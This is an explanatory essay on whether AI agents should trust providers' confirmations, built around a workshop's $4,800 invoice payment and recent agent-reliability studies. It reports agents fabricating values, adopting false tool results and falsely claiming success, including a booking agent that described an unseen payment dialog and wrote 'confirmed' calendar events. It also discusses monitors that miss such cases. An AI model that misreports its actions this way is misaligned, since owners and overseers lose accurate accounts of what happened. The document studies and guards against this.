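# How far an AI agent should trust a provider's confirmation that an action completed

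## What a confirmation is and why it can be wrong

A confirmation is a statement by an outside service about the status of an action someone has asked it to carry out, such as a payment, a booking, an email or the deletion of a file. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets the model's output change things elsewhere. Agents depend on confirmations more than most users do, because after sending a request, an agent usually sees nothing of the result except the service's answer.

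### The parties and the invoice

Suppose a small furniture workshop owes its timber supplier $4,800 on invoice 2207, due on 30 October. The workshop's bookkeeper has approved the invoice and left the payment to an agent, which sends it through a payment provider on 28 October. The workshop is the owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is the outside service that carries out the agent's requests. The runtime is the software that runs the model, sends its tool calls to the provider and returns the results to it. The target system is the one whose state has to change, in this case the ledger of the supplier's bank. The ledger of the workshop's own bank should show the same $4,800 leaving.

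Zhu and Cai's (2026) review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, makes nearly the same distinctions. It treats an agent as a configured system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness (their word for the runtime), the environment in which the action has its consequences, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The provider and the supplier's bank both belong to their "environment". Confirmations require separate names for the two, because problems arise when the provider's account of the payment doesn't match the bank's ledger. Zhu and Cai also account for people who, like the supplier, neither delegate nor operate anything but still bear the results.

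The model reads the invoice and writes a tool call, a short structured text that names an operation (create a payment) and its arguments (the amount, the supplier's account and the reference "invoice 2207"). The runtime adds the workshop's credentials and sends the request over the network. The provider checks the request, enters a payment in its own database and instructs the banks, and the supplier's bank later credits the account. That credit, with the matching debit at the workshop's bank, is the effect. The provider also sends back a response, such as a payment number and the word "succeeded", possibly before the credit. The runtime adds this response to the model's input, and the model writes to the bookkeeper that it has paid the invoice.

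The bookkeeper wants the supplier's account to have received exactly one payment of $4,800 from the workshop for invoice 2207 by 30 October. This is a postcondition, a testable statement of what must be true if the action has fully taken effect, and it doesn't mention the provider's response.

### Effect and response travel separately

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) write a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action the agent dispatches, r is the response, and S and S′ are the true states of the world before and after. They call a tool atomic if and only if r ≡ (S → S′), meaning the response faithfully encodes the change of state. They point out that earlier work on tool use mostly took this for granted.

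Real services often fail to meet the definition because the action changes the world along one path (the effect channel) and the result is reported back along another (the response channel). A fault on either path can leave the other unaffected. For example, the provider may enter the payment and instruct the banks before the connection breaks. The runtime then gives up after thirty seconds, and the model receives a "timeout" even though the money moves. A service may also return HTTP 200, the standard web code for success, when only part of a compound action has gone through.

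If the payment either happens or does not, and the provider either reports it done or does not, there are four combinations.

| | Provider reports the payment done | Provider does not report it done |
|---|---|---|
| Payment made | The owner pays $4,800 once and the books are right. | The supplier has its money and the agent cannot tell. If the agent pays again, the owner is out $9,600 and has to ask for half of it back. |
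| Payment not made | The agent marks the invoice as paid. Nobody looks again until the supplier complains, perhaps with a late fee or a held delivery. | The agent can still pay, at the cost of some delay. If it gives up, the invoice stays open, but the owner has a reason to look. |

The right-hand column includes error messages as well as silence. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services, injected faults into them, and compared what agents did with a ledger of the effects that occurred. Li tested timeouts and HTTP 500 responses, which report a general server error, in two versions: one where the service had carried out the request and one where it had not. The responses were byte-identical in both versions, so even an error message does not establish that nothing happened. Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent when the response is equally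 probable under both and every check the agent makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. After a timeout, three outcomes are observation-equivalent: the service never executed the request, it executed the request but the response was lost, or the request is still on its way and will take effect later.

In one of the faults Li tested, the network delivers a request twice, the service executes it twice, and the agent receives an ordinary success response. A confirmation that a payment was made is therefore correct only if the payment was made once, in full and to the right account. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, whether through a fault of this kind or through the agent's own second attempt, the agent reported the task as completed. Li injected the faults deliberately, so this figure does not measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

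Which of the two bad cells is worse depends on the action. A double payment to a regular supplier is a nuisance and probably recoverable, while a second copy of an email cannot be recalled. But a false "done" is harder to deal with because it gives the agent no reason to keep checking. For example, the procedure that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues designed for unreliable tools checks the state of the world only when the response is ambiguous. If the response is plain success, the procedure returns success at once, so it would miss a false one.

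### Why further messages cannot make both sides certain

Adding acknowledgements never removes all doubt about whether messages arrived, as a well-known argument called the Two Generals problem shows. The provider can acknowledge the request from the workshop's agent, and the agent can acknowledge that acknowledgement, but whoever sends the last message can't be sure it arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell a story from Jim Gray's 1978 notes on databases. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. On this night, every crossing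 happens to succeed.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A cannot tell that it arrived, and he knows B will not attack without it, so he needs an acknowledgement. B sends one, and it arrives too. But A will not attack without the acknowledgement, and B cannot tell whether A has it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A cannot tell whether B has received that message.

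The proof that no cleverer scheme exists runs by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack.

1. With no message delivered, B has not heard of the plan, and the generals cannot be sure of attacking together.
2. Assume that k delivered messages are not enough, and suppose that some scheme works with k + 1.
3. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without learning whether it arrived.
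4. The scheme guarantees that if one general attacks, both do. The general who was to receive the last message must therefore attack even if the messenger never reaches him.
5. The last message then made no difference, and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

Dahlin applies the paradox to a money transfer in lecture notes for a computer systems course. Moving $100 from a bank account to a Visa account means changing two machines together. Messages over an unreliable network cannot guarantee that this happens, even if every message gets through and no machine crashes.

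An agent can still learn whether it has paid an invoice, and Halpern and Moses explain why. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message B knows of the plan, and after the reply A knows that B knows. The generals need infinitely many levels ("A knows that B knows that A knows...") because each will act only if the other does. The workshop's agent needs only the second level, because the supplier does not care whether the provider knows that the agent knows. The agent only has to find out whether the provider has paid, and a single truthful reply is enough for that.

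Under their definition of knowledge, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that it cannot distinguish from the present one. If the provider sends "succeeded" only after paying, the supplier has its money in every situation consistent with that message. After a timeout, the payment has happened in some of the consistent situations but not in others.

Suppose the link loses one message in a hundred, independently in each direction, and the provider pays whenever a request reaches it. The request is lost with probability 0.01. The request arrives but the reply is lost with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the agent hears nothing, the probability that the provider has paid is therefore 0.0099 / 0.0199, or just under one half, whereas a truthful reply settles the matter. The agent can also ask again, since asking about the status of a payment moves no money. Each question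 goes unanswered with probability 0.0199, and three in a row go unanswered about eight times in a million. Real losses come in clusters, so repeated failures are more likely during an outage, and an answer of "no such payment" may come back while the original request is still in transit. The theorem rules out a guarantee for both sides, but one side can still have a high probability of learning the outcome.

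Some of the difficulty also applies to the invoice. The provider cannot be sure that its last response arrived, so when a second request for $4,800 comes in, it cannot tell from the content alone whether this is a retry or a new order. An idempotency key addresses this problem. It is an identifier sent with the request so that the provider carries out a repeated request only once, which lets the agent retry safely without first finding out what happened. No exchange of messages can guarantee that the workshop's books and the provider's books change at the same instant, but this hardly matters for an invoice due in two days. Halpern and Moses show that many practical systems can achieve weaker kinds of coordination, in which both parties act eventually or within a bounded time.

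The puzzle also assumes that every message is honest. The enemy captures messengers but never sends a forged note, and neither general lies. Halpern and Moses build the same condition into their definition of knowledge, under which only true things can be known. An agent that receives a real confirmation can't assume it is true.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some jobs can be done completely only by the programs at the two ends of a network, because only those programs have the necessary information. Confirming that a request has been acted on is one of these jobs. The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" each time it delivered a message to the target computer. The packet helped to control congestion, but applications got little use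 out of it, because a computer can receive a message and then crash, refuse the request, or carry it out wrongly. The sender wants an answer that only the target application can give, either "I did it" or "I didn't."

Their main example requires more than such an answer. A program must move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk. The disk may misread, the software may copy a block wrongly, a processor may make an error, the network may drop a packet, or either machine may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats. A careful program therefore stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. After B has written the file, B's part of the program reads it back from the disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. The program declares the transfer complete only if the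 two numbers match. B's report is based on what is on the disk, which is better evidence than a report that the write command returned without an error.

To apply this to invoice 2207, we must decide where the ends are, and Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying them takes care. The bookkeeper asked for the supplier to be paid, so the far end is the supplier's account and the provider, however capable, is part of the path. If she had asked only for a payment order to exist at the provider, the provider would be the end and its "done" would be the right kind of answer.

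A sender may still need a final acknowledgement even when the provider takes responsibility for getting the money there. Saltzer and colleagues consider this arrangement, in which the target computer accepts responsibility for the action when it accepts the message. They grant that it removes the need for a final acknowledgement in some applications, but not where the target may fail or refuse, because the sender has to be told if that happens. The invoice is one of these cases, since a bank can refuse a credit to a closed account.

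Reliability along the way is still useful. On a network that drops one message in a hundred, a long file would almost never arrive intact without some repair at the lower levels. Similarly, checks at the far end find fewer problems when the provider is dependable, which affects how much checking is worthwhile. But even a dependable provider's confirmation is not an observation of the supplier's account.

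### Four sources of a wrong confirmation

The most innocent cause of a wrong confirmation is honest error. Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at M.I.T., where gateways (computers that pass data from one network to the next) linked several local networks. The system verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers concluded that transmission was reliable. But the checksums didn't protect data while it was inside a gateway, and one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. An operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and their owners ended up comparing the files by hand with old printed listings. A payment provider could make the same kind of mistake if it recorded a payment as "paid" while its instruction to the bank was stuck in a queue.

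A confirmation may also be true but refer to an earlier stage than the reader assumes. The ARPANET packet was one example. Another was the "wait" message that M.I.T.'s Compatible Time-Sharing System printed on the terminal whenever a user entered a command. It gave some reassurance when crashes were frequent, but it did not mean that the command had run. If the provider answers "accepted" and the model reports "paid" to the bookkeeper, the model has misread the answer, and a more truthful provider would not prevent that mistake.

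Forgery is different because the provider did not make the statement. An outsider composes a message that looks like the provider's, or alters a real one on its way. Someone who had diverted the $4,800 to another account would have good reason to send the workshop a false notice of payment, since it would keep the bookkeeper from looking. Encryption inside the network does not remove this danger. Saltzer and colleagues observe that the data are unencrypted once they reach the target computer and pass to the application, and that the application itself must still check that a message is authentic.

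Finally, the provider may deliberately misstate what it did. The message then comes from the right sender and refers to the right payment, but it is false. A provider short of cash might report payments that it has not yet funded, or an employee might alter a status to cover a mistake. To the workshop this looks just like an honest error. Asking again may expose an honest error, but a provider that misstates on purpose can give the same false answer every time. Even the careful file transfer would fail here, because a dishonest computer B could compute the checksum from the incoming data, discard the file, and return the correct number. The workshop therefore needs evidence from a source that the provider does not control. Its bank can show whether $4,800 left the account, and the supplier can look up whether it arrived.

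## How readily agents accept wrong tool results

An agent looks for evidence beyond the provider's response only if something makes it doubt that response. In 2026 several research groups measured how often this happens by tampering with tool results and recording what the model did next. Models reported most failures that a tool labelled as such, but they passed on a large share of wrong results that looked normal. Most of the tests concern information the agent asked for, such as a search result or an account balance, so they are only indirect evidence about payments.

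### Signalled and unsignalled failure

A tool's response usually consists of data and an envelope, the part that reports how the call went, often in a field called "status". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure signalled if the envelope reports that the call did not succeed, and unsignalled if the envelope reports success although the data are missing, damaged or otherwise useless. For example, "error: account closed" from the workshop's provider is a signalled failure. An "ok" with a blank payment number is an unsignalled one, though a careful reader could still spot it. A false "succeeded" with a proper payment number is harder to spot because nothing in the response shows that it is false.

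Commercial services can fail without reporting an error, even when nobody has tampered with them. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes four calls to a people-search service, all of which returned HTTP 200 and no error. In one, the caller wrote a company-size range in the wrong format, and the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 records, most of them for companies outside the range. Another call used a job title the service did not recognise and got zero results, as if no such people existed. An empty result may look odd to the agent, but a long list of real records doesn't.

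### Plausible wrong values

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and corrupted what the tools returned. The models answered 418 factual questions with web search, summarised documents with a second language model (a sub-agent), and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. In the main condition the errors were fairly plausible. Search results might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The researchers replaced one of the main claims in a sub-agent's summary with a false one. They multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half of the arithmetic problems.

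Among cases where the false content reached the agent, the adoption rate is the share in which that content appears in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on items that the model gets right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
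| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The averages combine very different results across models and tools. In the arithmetic test, Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the wrong numbers and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%, but Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the false search results. No model consistently resisted errors from all three tools. When search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models still repeated it 12.6% of the time. The researchers also ran part of the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted the plausible false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

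Adopting a tool's result is often the right thing to do. People give models search tools because the models don't know this week's facts, and a calculator is usually more reliable than a model's own arithmetic. So even an override can be a reasonable decision that turns out wrong. Adopting the result without a warning is harder to excuse. In the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content carried a warning, and only 1.5% did when Muse Glimmer is excluded. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs where they gave the wrong number, and in roughly two thirds of those runs the correct value appeared in the reasoning. If the workshop's agent has doubts about a payment, it may not tell the bookkeeper.

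An agent that has just sent a payment has no earlier knowledge of the outcome to check the provider's response against, so the adoption rate is the more relevant of the two measures. In the search test, agents adopted false results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, and the status of a payment sent a second ago is very new information. Agents may therefore accept false confirmations even more readily than they accepted false search results, although these tests did not measure this.

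Prompts slightly reduced the adoption of wrong results. When Yang and colleagues instructed six of the models to check conflicting results by making further tool calls, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% in search, from 39.0% to 35.2% with the sub-agent, and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic. Accuracy with correct results stayed about the same. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption further in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made them reject some correct results. In search, accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

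The design partly explains why checking achieved so little. Every search returned the same false answer, so searching again confirmed the model's mistake. The workshop's agent would have the same problem if it asked a provider that had recorded the payment wrongly. The arithmetic tool's errors were easier to detect, because a program that printed the number 2 would have returned something else.

Labels on the results had a similarly small effect. When each false search result was labeled "Low" for reliability and the prompt told the models to consider the labels, mean adoption was 70.3%, against 75.4% with no label. Adoption fell in all six models, so the effect seems real. But a low-reliability label means only that the source is sometimes wrong, not that this particular result is.

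### Unusable results with a status of "ok"

Sethi and colleagues tested how models respond when a tool returns nothing usable. Their benchmark has 1,024 items set in 16 fictional business systems, such as a bank or a warehouse. Each item asks for an exact value available only through the tool, such as a particular account's balance. The model must call the tool, which fails in one of eight ways. Retrying returns the same response, so an honest model can only report that it could not get the value.

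The researchers count an answer as dishonest if it states a value that the response cannot support, or if it declines and gives a made-up reason, such as a privacy policy. Their main prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Under this prompt, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. This figure covers the 688 items whose requested value falls within the tool's stated purpose; on the others, a model could truthfully blame the tool's limits. The type of failure made an enormous difference:

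| What the tool returned | Tool's status field | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

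Each row covers 86 items. Zero dishonest answers in 172 signalled failures is compatible with a true rate of one or two per cent, and under a more neutral prompt the rate was 1.2%. A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is several versions behind the Gemini 3.7 Flash in the search tests above. Three other models were tested under a few of the prompts and showed the same broad pattern, with higher rates in the smaller models.

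In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found similar results with different models and tasks. The experiment injected single faults into multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points.

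### Partial results, and a monitor that waits for an error

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used longer tasks and real software. Their agents worked through 30 tasks in a sandbox with a working file system, databases and a local web server. In each run, the researchers made one chosen call fail in one of nine ways, such as denying permission or returning only some of a query's rows. Every task had another route to the answer. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classed the run as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

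In 2,100 runs across four models, agents recovered correctly 45.6% of the time and fabricated 17.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often (5.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B most often (25.9%). Fabrication was most common when tools returned partial results (38.3% of runs). In one case, a file read returned only half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750.

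To test whether the content of the tool's response affected how often agents fabricated, the researchers kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the response. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial.

These results seem to conflict with the table above, where a cut-off response was the least harmful of the unsignalled failures. But Sethi and colleagues cut the response before the requested value, so the model had nothing to repeat. With half a table of revenues, a model could still add up the rows and get a total that looked like an answer. Models seem to go wrong most often when the response contains something that could pass for the answer. A provider's "succeeded" does this much better than "[REDACTED]" in a value field.

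Signals also did less to prevent fabrication in these agents than in Gemini 2.5 Flash. After a denied permission, agents still fabricated in 15.3% of runs. Longer tasks may be the reason, since an agent that cannot open one file usually has others it can use to piece together an answer.

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the fabrications to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears, without retrying the call or mentioning the problem, and builds on it. The fabrications don't appear to come mainly from agents that retried repeatedly, then gave up and guessed. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

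The researchers then added a monitor. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each step and could send the agent corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's values appeared in any tool output and recomputed sums and averages from the rows the agent had retrieved. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

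The monitor helped least with partial results, where agents needed it most. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and none appeared. The code check could not help much either, since $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received. For the same reason, a monitor that checked the agent's message to the bookkeeper against the provider's response would approve "I have paid the invoice" after a false "succeeded".

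### Writes that report success and change nothing

None of these experiments includes a false report that a write succeeded. Some involve web searches or balance lookups, which don't change anything. In Kraishan's trials with wrong values, the action took effect correctly and only the report was wrong, which is the reverse of the bookkeeper's problem. There seem to be few experiments on writes that return success but do nothing, and they come from server administration and file storage rather than payments.

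The closest match is *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether the user really wants to delete some files. Most of the runtimes it tested start such a program with its input closed when no terminal is attached, so nobody can answer. Of 156 such commands, 18 then defaulted to "no", did nothing, and exited with status 0, the conventional code for success. One of these was a command that clears unused data from Docker, a system for running software in containers. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for.

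Status 0 correctly shows that the program ended normally, but it is a mistake to read it as proof that the files are gone. Agents made that kind of mistake fairly often. Five models each made three attempts at 15 tasks in which a program would take the required action only after its question was answered. They wrongly claimed success in 34 of the 225 runs. Not all 34 claims followed a write that did nothing, because in some tasks the unanswered program carried out a forbidden action, failed or hung.

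Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents using a live multi-site storage service to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it had arrived, with a deadline of 30 seconds. In 56 runs they delayed the transfer by 35 seconds. The service accepted the calls and its health indicators stayed normal, but the file did not arrive in time. Agents reported the copy as complete in 37 of these runs.

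A delayed file may still arrive, but some of the models produced a true empty success without any intervention by the researchers. They gave the second site's display name where the service required an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but copied nothing. In a later comparison on the same task, this kind of error occurred in 10 of 56 runs, and it disappeared when the prompt supplied the exact target. Similarly, if a payment provider accepted an order with an unusable account reference, the workshop would receive a genuine response but its supplier would not be paid.

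Two smaller cases show that a write can also be undone or blocked. In a test described in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, they reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write succeeded before the fault returned. In an April 2026 incident described in *Resilient Write* (2026), a safety filter blocked an agent from saving a document because the text resembled a password. The agent received no structured error and kept trying to save the same text.

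These experiments don't measure how often this happens with payments, and payment providers may well validate their inputs more strictly than a command-line tool does. But the experiments show that agents accept empty successes, and that these arise from ordinary defaults and mistyped identifiers as well as deliberate sabotage.

### Why naming the failure works better than asking for care

Telling an agent to be careful does not reliably help. Kraishan added a prompt line asking the agent to check each result, which made no difference to how often the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed a fault. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission but went from 38% to 40% after a partial result. The instruction helped when the response showed that something was wrong, but an agent that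 believes its data are complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

Sethi and colleagues had much more success with a few lines that list the results that count as failures and require the model to begin its answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". This declaration is separate from the status field that the tool returns, which still read "ok" in six of the eight failure types. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of the 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). An instruction to verify the result, with no declaration, left the rate at 6.54% when the researchers added it to the prompt, and at 4.51% when they used it to replace the instruction to rely on the tool's value.

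They attribute this to the other prompts, which tell the model to answer and give it no alternative when it cannot. With the declaration, the model must choose between two permitted outcomes, one of which is failure, before it starts to write an answer. The researchers audited the standard prompts of nine widely available agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. When they added the declaration to three of these prompts, dishonest answers fell in each case. With CrewAI, they fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the business systems held back for the final test.

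The declaration may help less elsewhere. The researchers tested it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The declaration's list of failures (an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and so on) closely matches the faults in the benchmark, so the list may explain some of the improvement that they attribute to the named state. Every item involved a failed call, so the results don't show how often the declaration would make a model reject a good response. The declaration also works by getting the model to look for a visible defect. A false "succeeded" for $4,800 to the right account has none, so the model would presumably declare it "OK".

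A status field that the tool or the runtime fills in can give the model a fact it did not have, which no prompt can do. Yang and colleagues also built the tool that gives *RECEIPT* its name. It keeps a program's input open, detects that the program is waiting for an answer, stops it and reports the question to the agent. In the command-line tests, this reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9. A version that stopped the program in the same way but gave only a one-line notice of the interruption reduced them to 20. The agents and their instructions were the same throughout, so much of the improvement came from telling the agents what had happened.

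Even a vague signal can be enough to correct an agent if it comes from a part of the system that has an accurate record of what happened. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) forged the result of a verification step, so that the agent got a positive answer although no check had run. GPT-4o mini, an older model, met all the requirements of the task, including a real check, in 1 of 24 runs. It met them in 23 of 24 when the runtime, whose own records showed that the check was missing, could give the agent one more turn with a neutral reminder that did not mention the forgery. The two stronger models in the test gained less from the reminder, but they had done better without it.

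Sethi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, flagging unsignalled failures before the model sees them. The workshop's runtime could do this by comparing each of the provider's responses with the request. If the payment number were missing, or the amount read $480 instead of $4,800, the runtime would give the model an explicit warning in place of the provider's "ok".

The researchers' two values, "ok" and "failed", are enough for a lookup, which an agent can safely repeat if it fails. For a payment, the runtime needs a third value, "unknown", to tell the model to find out what happened before it sends anything again. Li's experiments showed that an action may have completed even when the provider returns an error, and a payment may also have gone through when its number is missing, so a model that reads "failed" may pay the supplier twice. The runtime can attach "unknown" only to defects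 it can detect. If the provider returns a well-formed "succeeded" for a payment it never made, the runtime will pass it on as "ok", and a model that has learned to rely on the status field will treat the payment as made.

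## Keeping a record of the action that does not depend on the model's account

After the provider returns a false "succeeded", the model's message to the bookkeeper will probably repeat it. If that message is the workshop's only record of the payment, nobody can later compare the provider's answer with what the bookkeeper wanted, or even show that the agent requested the payment. The runtime is better placed to keep the record because the requests and responses pass through it, and it should start recording before the request leaves.

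### What to write down before sending

For any action that changes something outside the runtime, the entry needs an identifier, the arguments, the postcondition, the evidence that will close the action, and a deadline. On 28 October the runtime would store the following for invoice 2207:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation identifier | pay-2207-1 |
| Operation and arguments | Create payment: $4,800, supplier's account, reference "invoice 2207" |
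| Postcondition | By 30 October the supplier's account has received exactly one payment of $4,800 from the workshop for invoice 2207 |
| Closing evidence | One matching $4,800 debit at the workshop's bank, and word from the supplier that the money has arrived |
| Deadline | Noon on 29 October; if evidence is still missing, the runtime alerts the bookkeeper |

The runtime saves the entry to disk before it sends the request, and it does not send the request if the save fails. Databases do the same, using a technique called write-ahead logging, so they can recover after a crash. Suppose the runtime crashes a second after sending a request to pay a $4,800 invoice. When it restarts, it finds an open entry and can tell that the payment may be on its way. Without the entry, the agent would see an unpaid invoice and might pay it again. A crash just before sending would leave the same open entry even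 though no payment was requested, but this would only lead to an unnecessary check on whether the payment went through.

The identifier links later evidence to this payment, and the runtime can also send it to the provider as the idempotency key. The arguments come from the model's tool call, but the postcondition should come from the invoice that the bookkeeper approved. If the runtime took both from the tool call, a model that misread the amount as $480 would also set the test at $480, and the wrong payment would pass the test. Taking them from separate sources lets the runtime detect the mismatch before any money moves.

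It's best to name the evidence that will close an entry before the provider answers, because "succeeded" is much easier to accept as sufficient once it has arrived. The runtime should also store the provider's answer, but that answer alone doesn't close this entry. Without a deadline, an entry whose evidence never arrived could stay open until the supplier complained.

Payments are similar enough that a template can supply most of these fields. For an unusual request, the model may have to write the postcondition itself, and may write it badly. But it would at least write it before seeing the result, so it couldn't tailor the postcondition to fit.

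### The narration, the call log and the provider's record

People can easily confuse three accounts of the payment, since all of them may contain the words "invoice 2207" and "paid".

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's narration | What the model told the owner | Whether any call took place |
| The runtime's log of calls | Which requests went through the runtime, when and with what arguments, and what came back | Whether the provider acted, and anything the agent did by another route |
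| The provider's record | What the provider entered about the payment, even if its response never reached the runtime | Whether the supplier's bank credited the account |

After a timeout, the log contains a request with no response, the provider's record may contain a completed payment, and the model's account could describe almost any outcome.

An agent's account of its actions can include events that the log does not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight booking in a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. The agent clicked "Pay" and received a reply with an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. It waited instead, then wrote that it could see a dialog announcing that the payment was complete. No tool output contained that dialog, and the next snapshot still showed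 the payment form. After another click, the agent claimed to see the reservation details, again without taking a snapshot. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was complete.

The calendar events make the error harder to find. A user who doubted the agent's message and checked the calendar would appear to find confirmation, but the same agent wrote both. If an entry made beforehand had specified the reservation page as the evidence needed to mark the booking complete, the booking would have stayed open.

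In another test, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook, but the call that sent the email contained no attachment. Two steps earlier, the model had noted in its reasoning that it would be unable to attach the file, but it left this out of the email. A manager who read only the email would have no reason to suspect a problem, but one who checked the log would see that nothing was attached.

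### How often agents claim a success that did not happen

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in two collections of published trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. The larger collection has 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a simulation of airline, retail and telecom customer service, with agents from eight model families. A program grades each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task required. It graded 8,146 runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

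Advani sorted the failures by matching the agent's last message against lists of phrases. A message like "your refund has been processed" counted as a false success, and one like "I'm unable to apply that" counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated personal apps, such as email, shopping and payments. The agent enters "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, so no one has to interpret its prose. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes entered "fail", since the others entered "success" whenever they finished. In all 1,879 trajectories in the final set, the agent failed the task and entered a status.

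| Setting | Failed runs | Share with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 48% for retail, and its introduction gives 44% to 52% for airline and retail, but the counts fit the lower figures. On tau2-bench the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to reason at length about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The AppWorld agents used much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so 75.8% is a poor guide to current ones.

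These are shares of failed runs, and most runs on tau2-bench succeeded. The share of success claims that are false is more useful to someone who has just read "I have paid the invoice". Assuming every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims in the airline and retail tasks were false, and 0.4% in telecom. The model's account is therefore some evidence that the action completed, though 12% is a very high error rate for a message about money.

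The phrase lists may overstate the problem a little. An agent that issued a refund against company policy and truthfully reported it would fail the task, and the method could count its report as a false success. A manual check of 200 labels found 91.5% of them correct, so such cases are probably a minority.

The telecom figure may be low because only in those tasks could the simulated customer check the state independently. If an agent says the phone is working again, the customer may reply that it isn't. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and troubleshooting a phone differs from changing a booking in other ways. If this explanation is right, letting a bookkeeper see the bank account would make an agent's false claims rarer as well as easier to catch.

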